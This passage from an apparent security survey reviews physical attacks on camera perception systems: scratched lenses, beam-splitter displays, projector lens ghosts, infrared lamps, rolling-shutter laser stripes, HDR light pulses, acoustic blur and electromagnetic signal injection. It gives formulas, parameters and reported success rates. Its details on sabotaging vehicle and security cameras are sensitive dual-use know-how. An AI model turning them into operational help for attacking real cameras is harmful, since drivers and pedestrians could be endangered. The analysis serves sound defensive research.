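An extra lens or a sticker changes every frame, but a scratch can stay almost invisible until a bright light shines on it. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) uses this in an attack called SLASH, in which fine scratches on a lens or its cover turn headlights and reflections into streaks. The streaks change a depth model's estimate of the distance to a vehicle. The scratch is fixed, but its effect depends on the light, so it doesn't fit neatly in the static class.

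Defocus helps this attacker. A sharp image of the scratch would be a thin line, but the camera spreads the light that the scratch scatters into a streak long enough to reach across part of a vehicle. He and colleagues model the streak as follows:

- It runs in the direction of the scratch.
- Its length depends on the defocus, as with the blur from a dot.
- Its centre is the point on the scratch's line in the image that lies closest to the light source.
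- Its strength falls with the distance e between the light source and that line, in proportion to exp(−e² ÷ 2σ²), where σ sets how quickly it fades.

Suppose a scratch corresponds to a vertical line 800 pixels from the left edge of the image, and σ is 100 pixels. A headlight 760 pixels from the edge produces a streak at 92% of full strength, while a headlight 500 pixels from the edge produces one at only 1%. The streak is level with the headlight and moves down the picture with it, so it can follow an approaching vehicle, which a sticker's blur can't do.

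The attacker chooses an angle and a position for each scratch, so two scratches require a search over only four numbers. The attacker searches for the values that give the lowest or highest average estimated distance over a series of frames, using only the outputs of a model that they can query beforehand.

He and colleagues tested SLASH by adding simulated streaks to the nuScenes driving dataset. For each sequence of 3 to 20 frames showing one vehicle, they optimised a pair of scratches and measured how much the distance estimates changed, as a percentage of the true distance. The effect was usually strongest at night.

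| Depth model, at night | Random scratches | Optimised to look closer | Optimised to look farther |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonoDepth2 | −7.8% | −29.1% | +8.5% |
| md4all | −3.3% | −32.4% | +23.0% |
| DCPI-Depth | +6.2% | −8.8% | +35.9% |

The headline figures of 32% closer and 36% farther are therefore averages for two different models, and they measure changes from each model's normal estimate, which may already be wrong. At night, md4all normally overestimates distance by 13.9%, so it would estimate that a vehicle 20 metres away was 22.8 metres away without the attack and 16.3 metres away with it.

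Models that detect vehicles and locate them in three dimensions were more resistant. Their distance estimates changed by at most 8.5%, perhaps because the models also use typical vehicle sizes. In daylight, the attack made them miss 6% to 8% of the vehicles they had detected in clean images.

These tests give the attacker an unrealistic advantage because each pair of scratches was tuned to the sequence used to test it. A real attacker has to make the scratches before meeting the vehicle, so He and colleagues also tested scratches on new scenes with different vehicles at similar distances and angles. The scratches kept between 24% and 92% of their effect, with a median of about 63%. For md4all at night, they kept 90% of the shift away from the camera but only 43% of the shift towards it.

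### Tests with real scratches

For the physical tests, He and colleagues mounted two cameras one above the other, one with a scratched cover and one with a clean cover. They used scratches optimised on nuScenes and didn't retune them for the test site. They had no measured distances outdoors, so they compared the distance estimates from the two cameras.

The attack worked best when a white SUV driving towards the cameras was 15 to 30 metres away. In the strongest daytime case, md4all estimated that the SUV was about 26 metres away, compared with 20 metres from the clean camera. The shifts reached about 4.7 metres by day and 7.0 metres at night. Acrylic and glass covers gave similar results.

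A control test is good evidence that the streaks caused the shifts. With the SUV's lights off at night, the scratched cover changed the estimates by only +0.1% on average for md4all and −1.6% for OVM3D, a three-dimensional detector. The night results need some caution, though, because the two cameras disagreed by 3.3% and 5.7% even when both had clean covers. All the moving tests used one vehicle at one site.

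The attack could also make the detector miss a vehicle entirely. When headlights pointed straight at the scratched camera, strong glare made OVM3D miss the vehicle in every frame, compared with 6.1% of frames for the clean camera.

The researchers also scratched the cover of one of the two lenses on a commercial stereo camera, which estimates distance by comparing two views. Despite the second view, the camera reported a surface about two metres away in the area of the streak, when the real surface was 21 metres away. A false obstacle that close could be more disruptive than a vehicle that seems a few metres out of place, but this result came from a single static scene.

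SLASH also works on models it wasn't designed for, but the attacker loses control over whether vehicles appear closer or farther away. At night, scratches designed for md4all reduced MonoDepth2's distance estimates by 19.1%, and those designed for DCPI-Depth reduced md4all's by 23.7%. Scratches made vehicles appear closer in MonoDepth2's and md4all's estimates and farther away in DCPI-Depth's, whichever model they were designed for. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's model may therefore cause needless braking when they wanted a collision.

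Scratches designed for depth models barely changed the distances reported by the three-dimensional detectors, but made them lose 13% to 52% of the vehicles.

The attack works only if there is a bright, compact light near the line of the scratch and the vehicle passes through roughly the part of the view the attacker designed the scratch for. Several other lights can also produce enough streaks to mask the intended one.

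The third condition is the cover's distance from the lens. The formula for the blur from a dot implies that a scratch farther from the lens makes a shorter streak. He and colleagues found that increasing this distance by about half shortened the predicted streak by 35%, while small errors in focal length affected it much less. They haven't tested cameras behind a windscreen, where the glass may be much farther from the lens.

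### One camera, everywhere it goes

An attacker who tampers with lenses doesn't have to alter any signs but needs physical access to each camera, which is the hardest part of the attack. Zolfi and colleagues assume that the attacker can reach the lens, for example through the supply chain, while He and colleagues assume that the attacker has a few unattended minutes while the vehicle is parked or being serviced. Someone with that much access could sabotage the vehicle in simpler ways, so these attacks make most sense for an attacker who wants the failure to look like an accident or a software fault.

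Because the change stays on the camera, even an unreliable attack has many chances to succeed. For example, if a scratch caused a dangerous error in the estimated distance for 1% of oncoming vehicles, and these errors were independent, a camera that recorded 200 oncoming vehicles a night would have an 87% chance of at least one such error each night.

The owner also has many chances to notice. A sticker or an added lens alters every picture, including those of parked cars and garage walls, and anyone who inspects the camera can find it. Scratches are harder to spot and look like ordinary wear, so a mechanic who finds one may not suspect an attack. But the attacker can't remove these changes without returning to the car, and can't choose which of the night's 200 vehicles the camera will misjudge.

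## Patterns of light added at the lens while the camera runs

Unlike a sticker, a display at the lens can stay dark between signs and show a different pattern for each one. An attacker can also shine changing light into the lens from the roadside without touching the camera, but the light has to hit a small and often moving target.

### A display the camera looks through

Han and colleagues built EvilEye around a beam splitter, a piece of glass that lets half the light through and reflects the other half. Light from the road passes through the glass to the lens, while light from a small screen reflects off the glass into the same lens. The camera records the sum. In the earlier equation for a pixel, m is about one half and V is the light from the screen. The prototype is slightly larger than a smartwatch.

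The second sensor, which EvilEye uses to select a stored pattern, could be another camera beside the first or a GPS receiver with a map of traffic signs. The attacker could also watch from a distance and choose the pattern remotely. Han and colleagues tested the patterns in detail but report no trial of the second sensor. When they compared changing patterns with a single fixed one, they used simulated routes and assumed that the device always showed the right pattern.

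The screen can show finer detail than a lens sticker if its light travels farther to reach the lens. For the example camera in the previous section, the blur formula gives a spread of 300 pixels for a tiny dot 10 mm in front of the camera and 60 pixels for one at 50 mm.

### Predicting what the camera will record

A pattern on the screen looks different in the recorded image. The screen's colours don't match the camera's colour filters, the pattern is out of focus, and the camera's processing changes it further. Han and colleagues trained a neural network, T, to predict the combined effect:

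I_p = T(I_d)

Here I_d is the digital pattern sent to the screen and I_p is the pattern in the recorded image. To train the network, the researchers showed 10,000 random patterns on the screen and recorded each one with the camera. They used 80% of the pairs for training and the rest to check the network's predictions.

The network in SLAP, the projector attack on stop signs, predicted one colour at a time. EvilEye's network has to take in the whole pattern at once, because blur mixes light from many parts of the screen into each recorded pixel. The reported errors imply that its predictions were typically off by about 1.4% of full brightness, compared with about 9% for a network of the simpler type that SLAP used.

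Each pattern is a sum of soft coloured dots:

I_d = Σ α · exp(−β · d² ÷ r²) · γ

As in the formula for lens stickers, d is the distance from a dot's centre, r is the dot's radius and γ is its colour, while α sets its strength and β sets how it fades. Suppose α and β are both 1, and a pixel lies at the centre of one dot, with a red value of 0.4, and one radius from the centre of another, with a red value of 0.5. The pixel gets a red value of 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.37, or about 0.58.

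The dots on the screen only add light, unlike those on a lens sticker, so they can tint a stop sign's white letters or reduce the contrast between the letters and their background, but can't darken the letters.

Simple dots also make the network easier to train. Han and colleagues first let the dots' size and strength vary too, but the network couldn't learn a reliable mapping from so many combinations, so they varied only position and colour. They trained the network on patterns of 10, 30 and 50 dots but used 100 in the attack, so its predictions for the final patterns may have been less accurate than the error figures indicate.

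### Choosing the dots in two stages

For each type of sign, the optimiser looks for the dots that do the most damage on average over many pictures x of that sign:

minimise E[ ℓ( F(x + T(I_d)) ) ]

F is the recognition model, and ℓ is low when the model is wrong. For a classifier, any wrong label counts as an error. For a detector, ℓ is the average "stop sign" score over all the boxes the detector proposes. The researchers prepared 1,000 pictures of each type of sign, varying the background, distance, angle and light level (30 to 3,000 lux).

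The first stage is a coarse search like the one used for lens stickers. It searches one dot at a time over a grid of positions and a fixed list of colours.

The second stage starts from that result and uses gradients through both T and F to move each dot slightly and adjust its colour, which is no longer limited to the fixed list. Han and colleagues needed both stages because the results of the gradient search alone varied greatly with its starting point.

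### Tests on three-centimetre signs

The signs in the tests were models about 3 cm wide, placed no more than 47 cm from the camera. At 47 cm, they appear as large in the image as a real stop sign 12 metres away. This setup leaves out the vibration and motion blur of driving, and most of the approach, since a car at 50 km/h covers the last 12 metres in 0.9 seconds. Even the outdoor tests used these miniature signs, set up beside a road.

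All the tests used one camera with its exposure and white balance fixed, which made it much easier to predict how the camera would record the screen's light. If a car's camera cut its exposure time to a quarter in bright light, it would record the screen's light at a quarter of the strength the network had predicted. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their patterns work only on a specific camera.

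Han and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 classifier, which they had trained on 17 types of sign, and two detectors, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, which they could test only on stop signs. The success rate is the share of video frames in which the classifier gave a wrong label or the detector missed the sign. Against ResNet-50, it was 100% from 120 to 600 lux, 92.7% at 1,500 lux and 88.7% at 3,000 lux. Against the detectors, the attack succeeded outdoors in nearly every frame up to 600 lux, and less often in brighter light. They describe 600 lux as an overcast afternoon under some cover, and 3,000 lux as noon on an overcast day.

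Patterns transferred well in some directions and not at all in others. Each cell below gives the success rate at 120 lux, then at 600 lux.

| Pattern designed for | Tested on ResNet-50 | Tested on YOLOv3 | Tested on Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | – | 68.0%, 13.8% | 98.3%, 33.3% |
| YOLOv3 | 0%, 0% | – | 100%, 86.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0%, 0% | 95.2%, 32.2% | – |

Han and colleagues point out that the two detectors do the same task and learned from the same dataset, while ResNet-50 differs in both. Their measure of success may also matter. To hide a sign from a detector, a pattern only has to push the sign's score below a threshold. A classifier has to choose one of its 17 labels, so "stop" can still be the highest-scoring label even after the pattern lowers its score.

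They also report a 100% success rate against Google's commercial vision service, with every pattern and at every light level. An attack succeeded if "stop sign" was not among the service's top predictions. The 100% is hard to interpret because they don't report how often the service missed the sign without an attack, and in the SLAP tests the same service often missed distant, unaltered signs.

### What 60,000 lux means with a filter

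In their conclusion, Han and colleagues claim a success rate of over 80% at 60,000 lux, which is direct sunlight. For the tests in bright sun, they put a grey filter on the side of the display facing the road, where it blocked about 90% of the light from the scene but none of the light from the screen.

In the invented example below, the screen adds 300 units of light and the surface behind it reflects half of the daylight. The beam splitter then halves what remains.

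| Light on the scene | Filter | Scene light at the camera | Screen's light compared with the scene's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 lux | No | 750 | 40% |
| 6,000 lux | No | 1,500 | 20% |
| 60,000 lux | No | 15,000 | 2% |
| 60,000 lux | Yes | 1,500 | 20% |

With the filter, the screen adds its pattern to as much scene light as it would at 6,000 lux without one. That is still twice the 3,000 lux of the brightest indoor test, but much easier than 60,000 lux without a filter.

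Another problem with the lux figure is that Han and colleagues measured 60,000 lux with the camera pointed towards the sun. The side of the sign facing the camera is then in shade and receives far less light than a meter facing the sun would show.

Dimming alone doesn't explain the filter's effect, either. At 40,000 lux with the filter, patterns made for Faster R-CNN hid the sign from YOLOv3 in 82.2% of frames, compared with 32.2% at 600 lux without it. The filter, or the shade, may have made the signs hard to recognise even with the screen off, but Han and colleagues don't discuss how well the models did then.

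A filter that makes the attack possible at noon could also reveal it after dark. The filter is a static change, so it darkens every picture, including those taken between signs. On a street lit to 30 lux, the camera would record the scene as if it were lit to 3 lux.

Han and colleagues understate earlier light-based attacks when they say these achieved rates similar to their own only below 120 lux. SLAP hid a stop sign from YOLOv3 in 96.5% of frames at 300 lux, and an attack from 2020 had some success at 4,000 lux without attaching anything to the camera.

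### Projecting a pattern through lens reflections

In the *GhostImage* attack (2020), Man, Li and Gerdes aimed a projector at the camera from a distance. A projector's direct light appears in the image at the projector's own position, so covering a sign with it would mean placing the projector in front of the sign, where it would block the camera's view. The researchers avoided this by using ghosts, the faint coloured shapes that appear when bright light reflects back and forth between the elements of a lens.

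A ghost appears away from the light that causes it. Man and colleagues moved a torch around in front of a camera and found that each ghost follows a simple rule:

G = O − (A − O) ÷ r

A is the position of the light in the image, O is the centre of the image, G is the position of the ghost, and r is a constant for that ghost. If r is 2 and the light is 300 pixels left of centre, the ghost is 150 pixels right of centre. The light can be outside the picture.

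An ordinary lamp produces a ghost of a single colour. A projector can form a coarse picture in the ghost, because it sends out many narrow beams of different colours and several of them can enter the same ghost. The beams spread out, so the number of coloured cells in the ghost falls with the square of the distance.

Man and colleagues first tried shrinking a picture of a traffic sign to fit the ghost. They used the ghost either to create a sign against a blackboard or to alter a real printed sign. The table shows the share of attempts in which a classifier trained on eight types of sign gave the label the attacker wanted.

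| Distance | Cells in the ghost | Creating a sign | Altering a real sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 32 × 32 | 41% | 33% |
| 2 m | 16 × 16 | 36% | 33% |
| 3 m | 8 × 8 | 34% | 34% |
| 4 m | 4 × 4 | 15% | 10% |
| 5 m | 2 × 2 | 10% | 0% |

A ghost at five metres could hold five or six cells per side according to the paper's formula, so the tests at longer distances were harder than necessary.

Optimising the pattern against the classifier raised the rates considerably, to as much as 100% at short range. The optimiser used a model of how the projector and camera change colours and brightness. Each pattern took 10 to 30 seconds to compute, so this attacker would also have to prepare patterns in advance. The researchers cropped each picture to the ghost before classifying it, so no detector had to find the ghost first. In one example, however, YOLOv3 did detect a projected stop sign.

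Automatic exposure helps the attacker by darkening the real scene. Man and colleagues model the darkening as

γ = ambient light ÷ (ambient light + projector's light at the lens)

With 300 lux of ambient light and 400 lux from the projector, γ is 0.43, so the real sign appears at less than half its normal brightness. The effect resembles EvilEye's filter, but here the camera causes the dimming. Man and colleagues estimate that a reliable attack needs about a third more light from the projector than from the surroundings. At noon on a sunny day, with 40,000 lux of ambient light, the projector would have to deliver about 53,000 lux to the lens.

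They tested this limit outdoors, with the camera on a car's bonnet and the projector on the kerb about four metres away. The attack failed completely at noon. It produced the attacker's label in 51% of attempts at dusk, when they measured 4,000 lux, and in 42.9% at night. Some changes were much more reliable than others, and turning a stop sign into a yield sign worked every time at dusk and at night.

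The attack also worked on a camera with a simpler lens, though less well, creating the attacker's sign in 75% of attempts at one metre and 12.5% at four metres. Every attempt succeeded against an indoor security camera, but that test was easy because any wrong label counted and the "intruders" were six photographs of items such as sunglasses and sweatshirts, shown on a monitor.

### Why a moving camera is hard to hit

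The ghost has to cover a real sign almost exactly to alter it. Man and colleagues assume the attacker can track the camera and cite earlier work on tracking, but they didn't combine it with their attack.

The alignment fails quickly as the car moves. For example, a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels views a sign 20 metres ahead and 150 pixels right of centre. A projector four metres ahead appears 300 pixels left of centre and puts a ghost exactly on the sign, with r = 2. After the car moves forward one metre, the sign is 158 pixels from the centre and the ghost is 200 pixels from it. The 42-pixel gap is wider than the sign, and at 50 km/h it opens in 0.07 seconds. A projector beside the sign would keep the ghost aligned with it, but from 20 metres away the ghost would contain only one or two cells a side.

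The beam also has to be steady. The paper's figures imply that, at four metres, the projected picture is 20 cm wide but the ghost contains a piece of it only about 1.2 mm wide. If the camera moves sideways by a millimetre, most of the pattern in the ghost changes. Repeating the pattern across the whole picture would help, but the pattern would still shift within the ghost.

Creating a false sign avoids the first problem, because the ghost doesn't have to match anything in the scene. An attacker using this method therefore has a better chance of making a moving car stop than of making it miss a stop sign.

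### Simpler lights: flares and infrared

A later attack by Zhang and colleagues uses the flare itself as the perturbation. As He and colleagues describe it, the attacker selects a flare from simulated examples and optimises its position so that it lands on a traffic sign. A plain flare gives the attacker less control than a picture inside a ghost and still has to land on the sign, but it doesn't need a projector's fine beams, so the loss of resolution with distance should matter less.

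DoubleStar shines two bright lights at a stereo camera to distort its distance estimates. A stereo camera calculates distance from how far an object shifts between its two views. If the lenses are 12 cm apart and the focal length is 1,000 pixels, an object 12 metres away shifts by 10 pixels. If the camera mistakes two different lights for one object that shifts by 40 pixels, it reports an object 3 metres away.

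Infrared light makes an attack harder to notice because people can't see it. In *I Can See the Light*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2021; not the survey authors with the same surnames) shone infrared lamps into vehicle cameras, where the light appears magenta. The attacks on traffic signs described earlier instead reflect infrared light off the sign. The lamps don't have to produce a detailed pattern, because a bright reddish spot in the right place can pass for a red traffic light. A Tesla Model 3 mistook such a spot for one.

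The infrared lamps can also cause errors in software that estimates a vehicle's movement by tracking distinctive points from one frame to the next. A lamp stands out in the image, so the software may track it as one of those points. When the attacker moves the lamp or switches it off, the estimated path can be wrong. The light doesn't have to cover any object in the image, so this attacker avoids the alignment problem that limits GhostImage.

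Wang and colleagues surveyed 200 people and found that seven could see infrared light at the short wavelengths the team mainly used, but nobody could see wavelengths above 900 nanometres.

Drivers can't see infrared light, but an attack that uses it fails if the camera's filter blocks it. *Towards robust sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) cites an experiment in which infrared LEDs had no effect on the camera. Man and colleagues ruled out infrared for GhostImage because filters remove it easily. Han and colleagues add that sunlight, which contains plenty of infrared, interferes strongly with the attack.

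Kühr and colleagues rate the lamps as triggered but not dynamic, and their own display as dynamic because it can show new patterns. The lamps are also dynamic as this report uses the term, because the attacker can switch them while the camera runs.

### Attached hardware or remote light

An attacker who mounts a device on the camera doesn't have to keep aiming it as the car moves. EvilEye's pattern stays in the same place in the image, so the attacker has to measure the optics only once, unless the mount slips or a software update changes the camera's processing. The attacker can also add a filter against daylight and doesn't have to be nearby during the attack.

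The main difficulty is getting access to the camera, as with stickers and scratches. The device also needs power and is much easier to spot than either. Turning the screen off removes the pattern, but the glass in front of the lens still dims the view. Han and colleagues note that some cars disable automatic steering when they detect an obstruction. Anyone who finds the device has evidence of a deliberate attack, and the patterns may still be stored in it.

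Light shone from a distance leaves nothing on the camera. *Invisible CMOS Camera Dazzling for Conducting Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that light aimed at the lens also needs much less power than light that first has to reflect off an object. Man and colleagues say their beam is so narrow that pedestrians don't notice it. But the projector has to be within a few metres of the camera, and any video the victim saves will include the ghost image.

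The two methods therefore suit different targets. A security camera on a high wall may be out of reach, but it doesn't move, so an attacker with a projector has to aim only once. A car's camera is a poor target for a projector at the kerb but a better one for a display, provided that the attacker can get to the car while it is parked and the owner doesn't look closely at the camera afterwards.

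## Attacks on exposure, readout, stabilisation and signals

An attacker can also disturb how the camera works, using timed light, sound or electromagnetic interference. These methods alter the image while the camera runs and require nothing attached to the lens. They give the attacker less control over how the image changes than projecting a picture into the lens does, because the camera's electronics and software turn the disturbance into stripes, darkness or blur.

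### Stripes from row-by-row readout

With a rolling shutter, a brief flash into the lens brightens only the rows of pixels that are collecting light while it lasts. The height of the resulting stripe is roughly

rows in the stripe = (exposure time + duration of the flash) ÷ delay between rows

Suppose a camera has 1,000 rows and each starts collecting light 0.04 milliseconds after the one before, so a frame takes 40 milliseconds. Each row collects light for 0.2 milliseconds. A flash that begins 10 milliseconds into the frame and lasts 0.4 milliseconds reaches the rows that started between 9.8 and 10.4 milliseconds, so it appears as a stripe across rows 245 to 260. In dimmer surroundings the camera uses a longer exposure, so the flash reaches more rows and the stripe widens.

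| Surroundings | Exposure of each row | Height of the stripe | Longest time the flash reaches one row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright sun | 0.2 ms | 15 rows | 0.2 ms |
| Overcast day | 1 ms | 35 rows | 0.4 ms |
| Indoors | 10 ms | 260 rows | 0.4 ms |

The camera sets its exposure to keep the picture about equally bright, so the last column shows how strongly the flash stands out. The stripe is narrow and relatively weak in bright sun, while indoors it is twice as strong but spreads over a quarter of the picture.

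A flash that repeats every 40 milliseconds marks the same rows in every frame. If the interval is 40.04 milliseconds instead, the flash lands one row lower in each frame and drifts down the whole picture in 40 seconds.

Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues (2021) worked out this relationship in *They See Me Rollin'* and confirmed it on two cameras. They also pointed a flickering laser at seven rolling-shutter cameras, from cheap home cameras to a phone, and produced stripes in the images from all of them. Images from a camera that exposes the whole frame at once had no stripes.

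To measure the effect on object detectors, the researchers recorded stripes in a dark enclosure and laid them over driving and surveillance footage, producing about seven million altered frames. At the most damaging settings, the detector SSD lost up to 90% of the objects it had found in the clean frames, and the slower but more accurate Faster R-CNN lost up to 65%. The paper's abstract gives 75% as the maximum. Many narrow stripes hid more objects than a few wide ones with the same total light, and small objects were affected most. The researchers had shrunk the frames to 640 by 360 pixels before running the detectors, which probably made distant objects easier to hide. They also counted an object as hidden if the detector still reported it but drew the box too far from its original place.

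Köhler and colleagues did not optimise the stripes against a model. They assume that the attacker can't see the camera's picture, so the stripes appear at random vertical positions. The attacker can only choose in advance the stripe pattern that does the most damage on average. Knowing the camera helps with this choice, because the height of a stripe depends on the exposure. In the worst case they calculated, a wrong guess about the exposure made the stripe more than four times as tall as planned.

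*Invisible Perturbations* lit the object instead of the camera, using stripes optimised against a classifier. It names loss of synchronisation as one of the main difficulties, because a pattern that lands on the wrong image rows may no longer fool the model.

### A green stripe over a red light

Stripes at random heights can make a detector miss objects, but an attacker who wants to cause a specific mistake has to control where the stripe appears. In *Rolling Colors*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2022) shone a laser into a camera so that a green stripe covered a red traffic light, or a red stripe covered a green one.

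Driving software usually finds the traffic light first and then decides its colour, so the attacker has to cause an error in the second step without disrupting the first. A stripe that covered the whole light barely affected detection, but one that covered only part of it, or cut across one of its edges, sharply lowered the detector's confidence. Very wide stripes also made the light harder to detect.

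Yan and colleagues simulated the laser on existing pictures of traffic lights and searched for a brightness and direction that produced the wrong colour. This is a simple form of optimisation against a model, with only a few numbers to choose, and it uses only the model's outputs. It requires pictures of the traffic light, which they suggest an attacker could collect by driving the same model of car through the junction beforehand.

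| Test | Red read as green | Green read as red |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated laser, one setting for every traffic light | 14.5% | 26.8% |
| Simulated laser, best setting for each traffic light | 18.2% | 34.4% |
| Real laser, highest average | 30% | 86.25% |

The simulated results are percentages of about 500 traffic lights in driving photographs. The last row gives the best averages from tests with five cameras and two recognition systems, so it doesn't describe a typical camera. Choosing a separate setting for each traffic light added only a few percentage points, so an attacker could prepare one setting for all of them. Reading red as green, the more dangerous mistake, was harder to cause in every test.

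Yan and colleagues also report that the attack worked in consecutive frames against a moving vehicle from more than 40 metres away. The projector-based GhostImage attack worked only within a few metres. A laser beam spreads much less than a projector's, and a plain stripe has no fine detail to lose.

Timing is the harder problem. In the invented camera above, if the traffic light is 25 rows tall and the stripe is 65, the stripe covers all of the traffic light only when it starts within a range of about 40 rows. An attacker who begins flashing at a random moment therefore has a 4% chance of covering it. The attacker could let the stripe drift by one row per frame, but it would then fully cover the traffic light for only 1.6 seconds out of every 40.

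The traffic light also moves up the picture as the car approaches. If it hangs five metres above the camera and the focal length is 1,000 pixels, it appears 125 rows above the centre of the picture from 40 metres away and 167 rows above it from 30 metres. A car at 50 km/h covers those 10 metres in 0.7 seconds. By then, a stripe that was centred on the traffic light at the start would cover only about a fifth of it, so the attacker has to keep adjusting the timing.

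### Pulsed light and high-dynamic-range images

A single exposure often can't record both a bright sky and a dark pavement. Many cameras therefore take several exposures of different lengths in quick succession and merge them into one high-dynamic-range image. This works only if the lighting stays the same throughout. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) change the lighting between exposures by aiming pulses of light at the camera, an attack they call FLASH.

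Suppose a camera takes exposures of 1, 4 and 16 milliseconds, and a grey surface normally adds 5 units of brightness per millisecond. One pulse adds 120 units, all during the longest exposure.

| Exposure | Normal reading | Per millisecond | Reading with the pulse | Per millisecond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 ms | 20 | 5 | 20 | 5 |
| 16 ms | 80 | 5 | 200 | 12.5 |

The three exposures now give different brightness values for the surface, and the effect depends on the camera's software. It may darken the whole picture to compensate for the apparent brightness. It may also discard the long exposure, which holds most of the detail in dark areas, although Domeke and colleagues propose rejecting the inconsistent exposure as a defence.

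The attacker doesn't need to know when each exposure starts, because a longer exposure is likely to catch more pulses. The researchers chose one pulse rate to suit several common frame rates and used it on every camera. They didn't optimise the attack against a vision model, but that doesn't settle whether the result counts as an adversarial example. The attacker can't choose which part of the picture changes or whether it gets darker or brighter.

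### How eight camera platforms responded

Domeke and colleagues tested seven cameras in a dimly lit room, with the light two metres away. The eighth platform was the comma 3X, a device that runs the open-source driver-assistance software OpenPilot.

On the seven cameras, the paper compares FLASH with a continuous light that is equally bright at the camera and with a light that flashes at random frequencies. It calls a frame extremely darkened if the frame is at least 80% darker than under the comparison light.

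| Camera | Extremely darkened frames, compared with continuous light | Compared with random flashing |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 50.0% | 24.9% |
| Wyze Battery Cam Pro | 33.7% | 33.5% |
| Raspberry Pi Camera Module 3 | 0% | 8.0% |
| Raspberry Pi HQ Camera, without high dynamic range | 1.0% | 6.3% |
| Three other cameras | 0% | 0% |

The 50.0% means that half of the iPhone's frames were far darker than frames lightened by a bright lamp, rather than normal frames. In one set of recordings from the Wyze camera, the median brightness was 11.2 units with no added light, 68.2 with continuous light and 9.0 with FLASH. A frame with no attack would count as extremely darkened by this measure, because 11.2 is 84% below 68.2. FLASH made the picture only about 20% darker than it was with no added light.

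Adding light made the picture darker, which brightness alone can't explain. The Wyze camera's response is better evidence that timing matters. FLASH triggered the camera's automatic spotlight or infrared mode in all 10 trials, while continuous light and random flashing never triggered either.

FLASH also darkened frames from the camera without high dynamic range, which takes only one exposure per frame. It darkened them by at least half in 27.0% of cases compared with continuous light, and in 30.3% compared with random flashing. Merging exposures can't explain this effect, which may come from the way strong pulses disturb the camera's automatic exposure or rolling shutter. The researchers couldn't inspect the separate exposures inside the commercial cameras, so they relied on comparisons like these to argue that merging causes the worst failures.

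In the OpenPilot test, the vehicle was parked and the light stood three metres directly in front of the camera. With an open view and no equipment in place, OpenPilot displayed a green planned path. With an object ahead and the light off, it displayed a red blocked path. With the same object ahead and FLASH running, it displayed neither path.

In the recorded video, the area around a traffic cone was at least 50% darker than normal in 23.0% of frames, and the cone's contrast with its background fell by up to 90.8%. But in the typical frame, that area was brighter than normal. A speed-limit sign and a pedestrian were never severely darkened and were affected mainly by glare.

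This test didn't include continuous or randomly flashing light for comparison, so ordinary glare might also have removed the displayed path. The video sometimes showed a dark horizontal band, which could come from row-by-row readout as well as from merging. Domeke and colleagues don't claim that OpenPilot's object detection or planning failed, and the vehicle was parked, so the test didn't measure how the software would have driven.

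FLASH also needs darkness and a short distance. In simulations, the effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres, and extreme darkening occurred only at night. On the real iPhone, the median change in brightness fell from 60.6 units at two metres to 12.6 at eight. With the light at its normal distance, the change was 60.4 units in a completely dark room, but only 6.1 units, in the opposite direction, at 27 lux. Most lit rooms are brighter than that, so FLASH seems better suited to a security camera at night than to a car in daytime traffic.

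### Sound that makes a still camera blur

Phones and some other cameras use motion sensors to keep the picture steady. When the sensors detect a turn, a stabiliser shifts the lens or image sensor to compensate. Sound at the right pitch can make the tiny moving parts inside the motion sensors vibrate as if the camera were turning. The stabiliser then corrects for a movement that never happened, which blurs the picture. Ji and colleagues used this effect in the Poltergeist attack of 2021.

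The length of the smear is approximately

blur in pixels = focal length in pixels × false turning rate × exposure time

with the turning rate in radians per second. Take a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a false rate of 0.5, or about 29 degrees per second. With an exposure of 20 milliseconds, the picture smears by 10 pixels. With a one-millisecond exposure on a sunny day, it smears by only half a pixel.

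The same blur matters more for objects that appear smaller in the image. A 10-pixel smear extends over a third of the width of a stop sign 25 metres away and could make the lettering unreadable, but it is probably too short to hide a sign five metres away.

The attacker can influence the direction and length of the blur, which affects the whole picture, but can't add a colour or a shape. Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition*, describe Poltergeist as a black-box attack with a success rate of up to 46.2%. They don't say whether that is a share of frames or of trials, or which kind of error counted as a success.

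To disrupt a camera's stabiliser with sound, an attacker must know, or find by trial, which pitch affects the motion sensor, but doesn't have to match the sound to individual rows or pixels. Range is a serious limit because sound pressure in open air halves each time the distance doubles. The attack has no effect on a camera without a stabiliser that uses a motion sensor.

Zhou and colleagues included vertical, horizontal, radial and rotational blur, modelled on Poltergeist, in their camera-radar tests. They found that even moderate attacks on the camera image could severely reduce the accuracy of object detection and distance estimates. They applied the blur digitally, so the results show how much damage it can do, but not whether an attacker could create it with sound in a moving car.

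### Interference that writes into the pixels

Electromagnetic interference can add false signals after the sensor has converted light into electric charge. The most precise control comes from attacks on CCDs, an older type of image sensor that some industrial and scientific cameras still use. A CCD exposes all its pixels at once but then passes their charges one after another to a single measuring circuit. Interference that arrives on the way adds to whichever charge is passing:

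recorded brightness = gain × (charge from light + charge from interference)

If the interference changes in step with the readout, the attacker can brighten individual pixels. The interference can only add charge, so the attacker can't darken pixels, and pixels already at full brightness don't change.

In *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors*, Köhler, Baker and Martinovic (2021) used this method to write a conference banner into a dark picture, and Google's commercial vision service read the text correctly. They knew the sensor's readout rate from its technical data but couldn't tell when each frame began. The injected picture therefore appeared at an unpredictable position, sometimes split across two frames, and its colours were wrong.

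They also tried random interference on a barcode reader. At the most favourable camera settings, the share of frames in which it read a barcode fell from more than 99% to 1%. The attack had less effect when a longer exposure gave the bars more contrast. They didn't optimise the interference against the software in either test.

The antenna was three centimetres from the camera in both cases. At 50 centimetres the effect almost vanished, although the transmitter was weak and the test enclosure allowed no greater distance. Köhler and colleagues tried the same approach on two cameras with CMOS sensors, the type in nearly all phones and cars, and found no effect. They explain that a CMOS sensor measures charge within each pixel, so interference has less opportunity to enter before amplification.

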